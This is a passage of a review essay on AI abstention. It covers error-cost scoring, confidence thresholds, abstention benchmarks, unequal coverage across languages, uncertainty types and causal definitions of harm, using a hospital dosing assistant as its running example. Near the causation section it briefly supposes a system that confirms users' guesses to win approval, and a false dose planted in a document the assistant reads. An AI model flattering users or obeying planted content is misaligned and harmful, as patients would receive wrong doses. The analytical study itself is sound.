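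Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question. The prompt might say that each error loses 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% credit, since 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. A model can then use the penalty to decide whether to guess or abstain. With the scoring stated, GPT-5-mini beat o4-mini. This removes the guesswork about what the tester wants, but a nurse who types in a question doesn't attach a scoring rule. As Kalai and colleagues point out, the actual harm from an error varies a great deal from one context to the next. Making up the meaning of an acronym usually does less damage than making up the weight limit of a lift.

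### Whether models respond to stated costs

Stating the costs of errors helps only if models act on them. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested whether they do, using four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt gave the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and included an instruction to score as high as possible. The experiments mostly used models from 2024.

In the most extreme condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could only lose by answering. Yet on a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o refused to answer 7% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%. When the same models chose among four boxes, one of which held a prize, they refused 93% to 99% of the time under the same scoring, so they could do the arithmetic. In a sample of 100 outputs on the science questions, only 4 contained an expected-value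 calculation, compared with 95 of 100 for the boxes. In one output, the model put its confidence at 95%, with 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, and concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although the expected score was 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55.

Models performed better when they were prompted separately for the answer, then their confidence, then the decision. With a penalty of 8 on the science questions, the average score of six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31, where a perfect score is 1. But all six still scored below zero, which is worse than refusing every question.

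In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then asked the same questions again and allowed it to abstain. Its earlier confidence predicted when it abstained much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%.

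By Chow's rule, a threshold of 77% is right if the penalty for an error is 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, times the reward for a right answer. GPT-4o applied the threshold loosely. Abstaining cut its wrong answers from 363 to 134 but also cut its right answers from 637 to 300. With that penalty, its answers would score 300 − 3.3 × 134, or about −142, while abstaining every time would score 0. The prompt also included a warning that some questions might have no right answer and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry", so the 77% may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

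To test whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They found the average difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted that difference while it worked on new ones. The abstention rate was 66.5% when they pushed confidence down as far as they could and 7.0% when they pushed it up. This is good evidence of causation, at least in one model. (They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.)

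They also report that models can follow a threshold stated in the prompt, such as "answer only if you are more than 80% confident". The task in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, where results were poor, has an extra step. Models are given points and have to work out the threshold before they can compare their confidence with it, and the older models rarely did. Wording also matters. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma until the stated threshold reached 80%, and Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases to find a good one.

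### Costs that vary by question

In these experiments, every wrong answer within a test has the same cost. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each question its own cost. They collected 15,000 questions, half of which a model should answer and half of which it should refuse, for example because information is missing. To set the costs, they showed language models four questions at a time and had them pick the one where failure would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least serious. A statistical model then turned these choices into a cost L for each question.

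A right answer earns 1, and so does a refusal when refusing is right. A wrong answer costs L, and refusing an answerable question costs a fixed amount C, which they set to 2. For an answerable question, the threshold becomes

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

When C = 0, this reduces to Chow's rule. If L = 10, raising the penalty for refusing from C = 0 to C = 2 lowers the threshold for answering from 91% to 73%.

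They then tested 20 models. Their score, UtilityAUC, is an average over different limits on how many answers a system may give, scaled from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best).

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Refused when it should | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
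| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

Of the 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC. Letting models reason for longer made them more accurate but less willing to refuse. In the worst case, MiMo V2.5, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60% to 74%, but UtilityAUC fell from 0.748 to 0.691. Lei and colleagues also asked four models to assess the risk of each question before answering. For three of the four, this worked less well than a plain hint that refusing was allowed.

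These rankings depend on choices that a hospital might not share. Half of the questions call for a refusal, presumably a far larger share than among the questions nurses ask in practice, and this favours cautious models. The ranking was stable for values of C from 0.5 to 4, but it began to change at 8 and changed substantially at 16 and above. The costs also come from language models' judgements. When 25 people judged 1,500 of the questions, the correlation between their ranking and the models' was 0.71, which is fairly good but leaves room for disagreement about individual questions.

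### One threshold in many languages

Chow's rule gives a single threshold to everyone who faces the same costs, and this can affect groups very differently. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 virtual-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and sent them to three commercial systems that return a probability for every option. An application would handle a request automatically if the top probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise pass it to a person. For "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would get an automatic reply.

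Overall, gpt-6-luna cleared the threshold for 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones, partly because it was less accurate in languages other than English. But even among requests that a system got right in both English and another language, the English versions cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average depending on the system. Machine-translating every request into English beforehand reduced this gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

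Selective risk alone hardly shows the problem, because at most 8.2% of the automatic replies in any language were wrong. The application withheld correct answers to 32% of all requests in Swahili and 22% in English, and these made up most of the burden.

Thresholds fitted on English data can allow more errors in other languages. *XDecideBench* (2026) set thresholds to keep the error rate at 5% in English, then used them in other languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, error rates for six models rose to between 7.8% and 12.4% in German and French, and were higher still in languages with less text on the web. On requests like Yao and colleagues', the error rate stayed near the target, but one model, Jev, accepted only 10.8% of its decisions in Swahili, compared with 46.8% in English.

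Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't make coverage equal. When Yao and colleagues fitted every language's threshold to the same 5% error rate, English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the others. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, found a far larger difference with seven open models on school and university questions in 16 African languages. On average, a model could answer 7.6% of these questions, most confident first, without exceeding the error rate it had when it answered everything in English.

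About half of the shortfall is due to lower accuracy. If the models had ranked all their right answers above their wrong ones, they could have answered 51%. The rest is due to confidence scores that barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones in these languages. Recalibration brought stated confidence close to actual accuracy, but it can't change which answers a model is most confident about, so coverage didn't improve. Grimbly's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

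All of this can be consistent with minimizing expected cost. If a model is less likely to be right in Swahili, Chow's rule requires it to abstain more often in Swahili. Anyone who objects to that result is objecting on grounds other than total expected cost.

A related problem is that guarantees about average error can fail when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues used a standard method to choose one threshold that should keep selective risk below a set limit. When the mix of easy and hard topics changed moderately, the system exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each topic and level of difficulty eliminated the violations for two of three models on a science test, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

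### What an average hides

Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence also applies to expected loss. Suppose that, in every 1,000 answers, one assistant causes 100 losses of 1 and another causes a single loss of 100. Both average a loss of 0.1 per answer. A tail average, which is the average loss over a fixed share of the answers with the greatest losses, can show the difference.

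| Answers included | 100 losses of 1 | One loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The worst 1% is 10 answers. Each of the first assistant's 10 has a loss of 1, so the average is 1. The second assistant has one answer with a loss of 100 and nine with no loss, so its average is 10. This average is called the conditional value at risk. Researchers on bias use it for the worst-served share of a population, and here it applies to individual answers instead of groups. The result depends on the size of the tail the analyst chooses, and at 10% the two assistants have the same average.

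A defender of the single total can reasonably reply that if a hospital thinks one loss of 100 is worse than 100 losses of 1, then 100 was the wrong number. The hospital should assign that outcome a larger loss, say 500, and go back to comparing averages. In principle this always works, as long as the hospital can say how much worse each outcome is. But people usually find it much easier to agree that a death is worse than any number of wasted minutes than to agree on how much worse.

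Stochastic dominance lets us compare systems without agreeing on exactly how bad each loss is. The first assistant has first-order dominance over the second if, for every size of loss, it is no more likely to cause a loss of at least that size. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, its risk curve is never above the other's. It is then at least as good for everyone who agrees that greater losses are worse, however much worse they think they are. Neither assistant in the example dominates the other, because the first causes some loss on 10% of answers and the second on only 0.1%, but only the second can cause a loss of 100.

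Second-order dominance instead requires a system's tail average to be no higher than the other's for every size of tail. The first assistant meets this condition, so it is at least as good for anyone who thinks each additional unit of damage to the same person is at least as bad as the one before. If the second assistant's one large loss were 50 instead of 100, its overall average would be lower than the first's but its worst 1% would still be worse. Neither assistant would then dominate, and a hospital would have to decide how much weight to give the tail.

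*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) developed statistical tests for both kinds of dominance and used them to compare language models on toxic output and on drifting from instructions. Evidence about the tails is weaker for medical advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) scored three models' replies to 200 invented patient questions by counting risky phrases, such as instructions to stop a drug, with weights set by hand. The models differed most in their highest-scoring replies, but the score ignores whether the advice is correct, and the models were small and old.

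All of these measures need data on rare events. If each answer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 100, a test of 1,000 answers will miss such losses 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). The tester would then record a zero in every row of the second assistant's column.

### Whose costs, and which remedy

The single-cost argument does succeed against one use of types, which is to minimise decision risk and composite risk separately. The two conflict, and a hospital that knows its costs can do better by minimising the total. But there are two things a total can't replace.

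A total cost does not show who bears it. Suppose an assistant receives 500 requests in English and 500 in Swahili, and withholds right answers at the rates Yao and colleagues found for gpt-6-luna, 22% and 32%. It withholds 110 + 160 = 270 right answers. An assistant that withheld 27% in each language would also withhold 270, so the two totals are equal whenever every withheld answer has the same cost. Assigning a higher cost to answers withheld from Swahili speakers would separate them, but the analyst would then have to record language as a variable.

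The costs also differ between parties. A wrong dose harms the patient and perhaps exposes the hospital to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary refusal takes some of a nurse's time and barely affects the developer. Each could apply Chow's rule correctly and arrive at a different threshold, and the rule can't determine whose threshold the assistant should use.

The total also doesn't show which remedy would help most. The selective system's total of 1,180 consists of 600 for wrong answers to answerable questions, 500 for answers to unanswerable ones and 80 for right answers withheld. Another system might give only 10 wrong answers to answerable questions but answer 100 unanswerable ones, and also withhold 80 right answers. Its total would also be 1,180. The developer of the first system would gain most from a model that knows more about doses, and the developer of the second from a better way to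 detect that the right dose isn't on the list. To find that out, they would have to break the total down by kind of error.

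## Why an answer is uncertain

Suppose the hospital's assistant gives two wrong doses that do equal harm. In one case the drug is new, and the model has never seen any text about it. In the other, the nurse left out the patient's weight and the assistant assumed an average adult. These errors need different remedies. Training the model on recent drug labels would fix the first, but to avoid the second the assistant would have to ask the nurse for the patient's weight.

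### Five sources

| Why the answer is uncertain | Example | Would more training data help? | Would a clarifying question help? | Should the system abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question has no answer | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | Only by helping the model notice | No | Yes, and explain that she won two |
| It has several readings | When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | No | Yes: in which country? | Only if the user can't say |
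| Experts disagree | Should every healthy man of 55 have a prostate cancer test? | No | Rarely | It can report the views without picking one |
| The outcome is random | Will this coin land heads? | No | No | It can give the probability instead of a yes or no |
| The model lacks the knowledge | How many people lived in Ulm in 1950? | Yes, and so would a search | No | Yes, until it can find out |

The Harry Potter question comes from *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), which cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in a standard collection of Google queries are similarly ambiguous.

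Some form of abstention is acceptable in every row, at least as a fallback, so a test that records only whether a system abstained can't show why it should have. Shen and Kejriwal's single category of "ambiguous" questions can't show this either.

One question can also belong in several rows. "Will it rain tomorrow?" doesn't mention a place, depends partly on chance, and requires weather data that the model may not have. A good assistant would ask where, look up the forecast, and report the probability of rain.

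### Uncertainty in the world and in the model

Most research on uncertainty uses two categories. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as the outcome of a coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call these the irreducible and reducible parts of the total uncertainty. They quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% with little confidence because she has little data. They also note that the source of uncertainty might not matter to someone who has to make a prediction anyway. The source does matter when a system can ask a question or search for information instead.

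The usual way to calculate the two parts uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is 0 bits if one answer has all the probability and 1 bit if two answers have half each. Let x be the question, y the answer and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Several values of θ may fit the training data, and each amounts to a slightly different model. Then

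H[p(y | x)] = I(y; θ | x) + E_θ[H[p(y | x, θ)]].

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The last term is the average entropy of each model's own prediction, which researchers treat as aleatoric uncertainty. The middle term, called mutual information, is the difference between the other two. It measures how much the models disagree, and researchers treat it as epistemic uncertainty.

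Take two equally weighted models and the question of whether a dose is safe for a certain patient.

| Model A's probability of "yes" | Model B's probability of "yes" | Total (bits) | "Aleatoric" (bits) | "Epistemic" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in all three rows, so a single confidence score would be the same for each. Only the decomposition shows whether every model predicts about 50% or the models confidently predict opposite answers.

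This is hard to do with a language model because training many copies of one with billions of parameters is too expensive. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) keeps one model and varies the question instead. The model answers under several clarifications, such as "in Britain" and "in Japan", and disagreement between the answers counts as aleatoric. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the labels are reversed. If the answer is certainly "yes" under one reading and certainly "no" under the other, the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric, whereas the same numbers from two models were wholly epistemic.

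### Semantic entropy

Answers in sentences cause another problem, because a model can assign high probability to one fact but divide it among many phrasings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar address this in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) by measuring entropy over meanings. They sample several replies to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two replies belong together if each implies the other, which they check with another language model.

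Suppose an assistant answers the same dosage question ten times. It writes "Give 5 mg" four times, "The dose is 5 mg" three times, "Five milligrams" once and "Give 50 mg" twice. The entropy over wordings is 1.85 bits. Eight replies mean 5 milligrams and two mean 50, so the entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, is 0.72 bits. If all ten had meant 5 milligrams, the semantic entropy would be zero, however much the wording varied.

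Semantic entropy is hard to classify as either aleatoric or epistemic. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that it is exactly the aleatoric term of the decomposition, since it is computed from a single model. Yet researchers use it mainly to detect hallucinations, which are often due to missing knowledge. This can work because a model that doesn't know a fact often makes up a different answer each time it is asked. If it makes up the same answer every time, semantic entropy is zero and the error is not detected.

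### The case against two categories

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the last term of the formula, or the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data. Only this remaining uncertainty is irreducible in the intended sense, and the formula merely estimates it.

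The estimate can be poor. For the models at 90% and 10%, the formula puts the irreducible part at 0.47 bits. If the dose is safe for every such patient, enough data would bring both models to 100%, leaving no uncertainty. If it is safe for half of them and nothing could show which half, both models would end at 50% and one bit would remain. The formula gives 0.47 in both cases because it depends only on what the models predict now. In simulations simple enough for the true value to be calculated, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that such errors could be large with little data and shrank as the data grew.

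They would start from a decision and its costs instead. If p is what the model believes about an unknown z, its uncertainty is the loss it expects from the best available action a:

h[p] = min E_p[ℓ(a, z)], with the minimum over all actions a.

Suppose the assistant assigns an 80% probability to a dose being correct, and the loss is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining. Answering has an expected loss of 2, so abstaining is better and the uncertainty is 1. If the loss for a wrong answer is only 2, answering has an expected loss of 0.4, so answering is better and the uncertainty falls to 0.4, even though the probability is still 80%.

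The reducible part is then the expected fall in h after new information. Bickford Smith and colleagues mainly consider training data, but they allow a model to learn from text in its prompt, so a nurse's reply could count too. If her reply would settle the dose, asking her would reduce h by up to 1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. A developer could compare a search or more training data in the same way, which seems closer to what they need than a label. But the calculation relies on the model's beliefs, so it will give asking a low value if the model is overconfident.

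Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought about the two terms and show that some contradict each other. For example, a learner may have ruled out every model except two, one certain of "yes" and one certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between models, as in the formula, but close to zero if it means the number of models still in contention. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two parts had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so estimates meant to measure different things were nearly interchangeable.

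Conversation further blurs the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. No amount of training data would let a model answer without the dog's weight. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classes such uncertainty as aleatoric for that reason. But the owner can probably say what the dog weighs, so the uncertainty is also reducible. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a proposal from engineering to treat such uncertainty as epistemic until the system stops asking questions and as aleatoric afterwards. This is consistent, but it makes the category depend on what the system will do next.

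### Why researchers still use the split

Kirchhof and colleagues see some reason to keep the terms, which convey roughly what a method is for and remain useful in training, where developers choose which examples to collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise found that choosing examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy, even though mutual information was usually the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. They think mutual information works better because it tracks what the next few examples will teach the model.

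There is also evidence that separating out unclear questions improves predictions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), on medical questions, notes that measures of total uncertainty get much worse when a question is vague, and estimates the aleatoric part separately. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), knowing whether a question was ambiguous helped to predict a model's errors from its uncertainty, across every model, dataset and measure tested. Some of that paper's methods need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous, which a hospital may not have.

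These are good reasons to detect ambiguity, but they don't show that uncertainty comes in exactly two kinds. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides it into three: unclear input, gaps in knowledge, and the randomness with which a model picks its words. Each has its own remedy, which for the third is changing the sampling settings.

### Abstention by type of question

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench, which has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. They sorted the unanswerable ones into six types: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is subjective, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear. They also included answerable questions to detect models that abstain too readily. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small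 language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The judge counted "I don't know", a clarifying question and a correction of a false premise all as abstention. The scores therefore measure whether a model avoided a definite answer, but not whether it chose the right kind of response.

Average recall for the 20 models, all from 2024 and early 2025, ranged from 43% to 71%. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered recall from 66% to 46% for one model and from 71% to 43% for another.

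Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested newer models on one dataset for each type. The table gives their recall figures. Pan and colleagues list the stereotype questions under unclear intent, but the table counts them as missing context, as Kirichenko and colleagues do.

| Type of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
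| Subjective | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Missing context, questions about stereotypes | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Missing context, mathematics | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Answer may have changed | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

These models are no longer the latest, and the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with about 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per dataset, so a gap of ten percentage points may amount to only a few questions. Still, all three models failed to abstain on about a third or more of the questions with false premises and of the incomplete mathematics problems.

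The last row is probably misleading. The benchmark labels a question unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024, but all three models came out at least nine months later. They may have learned the new answers, in which case they were right to reply. So GPT-5.2's low score may not be due to overconfidence, which is how Pan and colleagues explain it. Whether a model lacks knowledge depends on the model as well as the question, so a fixed label can go out of date.

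A question's type also doesn't predict a model's behaviour very well. The two sets of questions with missing context are the same type, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall was 100% on one and 62.3% on the other. The spread was even wider in the original study, where OpenAI's o1 abstained on about 95% of school mathematics problems with the context removed, while recall was close to zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. For a hospital, the subject of a question may matter more than its type.

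### Whether different sources produce different behaviour

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) makes a better comparison by keeping the subject fixed and changing only the source of uncertainty. It uses 539 sets of three matched questions. The first question in each set has a single right answer, so only missing knowledge can make a model uncertain. The second has more than one right answer and asks for any one, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out so much detail that no interpretation is more likely than the others. The paper tests 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1.

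Each measure's score shows how well it picked out bad replies, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer, 0.43 on those with several, and 0.44 on a mix of unclear and single-answer questions. All 16 measures did worse, on average, when there was a source of uncertainty other than missing knowledge. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same pattern.

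The two added sources of uncertainty pushed the measures in opposite directions. If N answers are equally good and the model divides its probability evenly among them, the entropy is log N. With eight desert animals to choose from, that is 3 bits, even though all eight are correct. Semantic entropy doesn't correct for this, since "camel" and "scorpion" differ in meaning. On unclear questions, models usually settled on one reading and answered confidently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A system that withheld every answer above some level of uncertainty could therefore withhold a correct answer like "camel" but release a dose based on a guessed weight.

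*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify ambiguity when asked about it directly, but rarely produced clarifying questions unprompted. This is probably due in part to what training rewards.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can identify the source of their uncertainty. Each of 18 models had to answer each question or label it as either flawed or beyond the model's ability. Scores run from 0 to 100 and fall with both misses and false alarms. On questions that needed factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for detecting flawed questions and 29 for recognising its own limits. On mathematics, the version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning scored 85 for recognising its limits, and the version with it scored 0. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason treat questions as solvable by default,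 and label them flawed when they can't find a solution. A user wrongly told that a question is flawed would then keep adding detail, which wouldn't help the model answer it.

Claude Sonnet 4 did fairly well at both tasks, scoring between 67 and 87. But the flawed questions and the answerable ones came from different datasets, so some of this success may be due to differences in style.

The evidence from inside models is also mixed. Kamiński and colleagues trained detectors on the internal activity of six models. Detectors trained on one set of incomplete mathematics problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another (0.5 is chance). Detectors trained on SelfAware, which contains questions that nobody can answer, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets. These results suggest two separate signals, but when the researchers removed the part of the activity that word frequencies could predict,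 the score of these detectors rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. The researchers leave open whether the signals are separate.

This evidence supports separate categories for missing knowledge, unclear questions and questions with several right answers, at least for choosing a remedy. The evidence for the rest of the five sources is thinner. Kamiński and colleagues' other set of unanswerable questions combines controversial questions with questions about the future, and the matched questions include neither. These experiments therefore can't show whether models treat questions about a disputed cancer test differently from questions about a coin toss.

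## Who or what causes a harm

Suppose the hospital's assistant recommends 50 milligrams of a drug when the right dose is 5. The model may have made a mistake. The user may have asked for a false answer, perhaps to post it online as evidence that the higher dose is safe. A third party may have planted the figure in a document that the assistant read. Or the system may be pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, such as winning users' approval by confirming their guesses.

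The same answer can appear in all four cases and do the same damage to a patient. A loss that depends only on the answer and its consequences would then be the same too, so a taxonomy based on loss alone can't distinguish the cases. But they need very different remedies. Better training data might prevent the mistake, but it wouldn't address the planted document. To tell the cases apart, an analyst needs to know what caused the harm and whether anyone intended it.

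### Harm as a comparison

On the causal account, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under a stated alternative. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. Let a be the action, ā the default action to compare it with, and U a number for how well off a person is. Then

expected harm of a = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))],

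where U(ā) is how well off the same person would have been under the default, and E is the average over everyone affected. Because of the maximum, one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With treatment 1, the share of patients who survive is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as with treatment 2. If death counts as a loss of 1 and survival as a loss of 0, both treatments have an expected loss of 0.2.

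But their harms differ. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its harm compared with no treatment is zero. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients. If those patients were as likely as others to survive the disease, half of them would have lived without treatment, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Richens and colleagues write that doctors favour treatment 1 for this reason.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A clinical trial would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either one, so it couldn't distinguish the two treatments. The harm of treatment 2 is zero if everyone it kills would have died of the disease anyway, and 0.2 if they would all have survived without it. To choose a figure in between, an analyst needs a causal model of why patients respond as they do.

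Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that ignores causes and is computed from actions and outcomes alone can rank a needlessly harmful action best after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do less harm and be at least as good for people on average. Retraining the system after the change doesn't help, because the fault is in the objective.

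In a model fitted to trial data for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average benefit reduced harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. This would be a very good trade, but the 90% depends on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have done without the drug.

### What to compare with

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, reject the comparison with a single default action. They compare what happened with what every available alternative would have caused. Let o be the actual outcome, o′ the outcome under an alternative, u how good an outcome is for the person, and d a default level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. If the action caused o rather than o′, then

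harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and the analyst uses whichever alternative gives the largest value. The default level d prevents every missed windfall from counting as a harm. For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues set d at survival, since effective treatments exist.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed, compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 10% |
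| Patients harmed, compared with any alternative (Beckers and colleagues) | 16% | 20% |

The 16% are the patients who die after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). The 20% are all the patients treatment 2 kills, including those who would have died of the disease.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so leaving patients untreated would be preferable to treatment 2. That follows if the doctor cares only about minimising harm. But Richens and colleagues propose maximising average wellbeing minus λ times the harm, where λ is the extra weight on harm. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is better when λ is below 3. They also allow other defaults. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the natural comparison is with treatment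 1, and the harm is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Their own objection to the 16% is that Treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment, so people would normally call it less effective for some patients rather than harmful to them. This seems right for medicines, but it only shows that medicines are usually compared with no treatment.

In other cases, the default used to judge harm varies. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. Most people would agree that this harms a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips, but not one in a European country where nobody expects them. The causes and effects are the same in both places, and only the default differs.

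The choice of comparison matters for an AI adviser. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in models' medical advice were omissions. An omission usually harms nobody compared with having no assistant, because the doctor wouldn't have received that advice anyway. But if the assistant is compared with a competent specialist, almost all of these omissions would be harmful if a doctor followed the advice. A hospital that had replaced its specialists with the assistant would struggle to justify the first comparison.

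### When something else would have done the damage

Suppose a nurse follows the assistant's advice and gives a patient a fatal overdose. Without that advice, a faulty pump would have delivered the same overdose a minute later. Almost everyone would think the advice did harm, but a simple comparison of outcomes implies that it did not, because the patient would have died anyway. Philosophers call such cases preemption, and Beckers and colleagues discuss one in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him.

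They define causation in a way that lets the analyst hold some facts fixed. Here, the analyst holds fixed the fact that the pump did not kill the patient. If the assistant's answer then changes, the patient lives, so the answer caused the death. Richens and colleagues instead count only the direct path from the answer to the patient, and ignore the answer's effect on what the pump would have done. Both methods give the intuitive result in this case.

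Holding facts fixed can also produce strange results. Richens and colleagues imagine a drowning soldier whose officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot. The first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. On the definition from Beckers and colleagues, the officer therefore harmed the soldier by not attempting a rescue, even though the soldier would have died either way.

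This objection is a good one, but Richens and colleagues avoid it by letting the analyst choose which causal paths to count. Beckers and colleagues reply that no principled rule exists for choosing them. Neither side has a formula that an analyst could apply to every case without using judgement.

The formulas can still help people see where they disagree. In another example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car will hit a stationary one in 8 seconds, and its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, its driver. The manufacturer argues that the only alternative was to do nothing, which would have injured Bob more. Bob argues that the car could have alerted him and he would have avoided both the stationary car and the fence. They agree about what happened but disagree about which actions belong in the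 model. A hospital and a developer might have the same argument about whether an assistant could have abstained.

The causal account can also trace a harm to more than one person or system. If someone plants a false dose in a document, the assistant repeats it, and a nurse acts on it, changing any of these three actions might have prevented the harm to the patient. All three can therefore count as causes, although only one of those involved may have intended the harm.

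### Aims and side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking what would have made an action pointless. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome o of its action a if there is an alternative a′ that would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to produce o:

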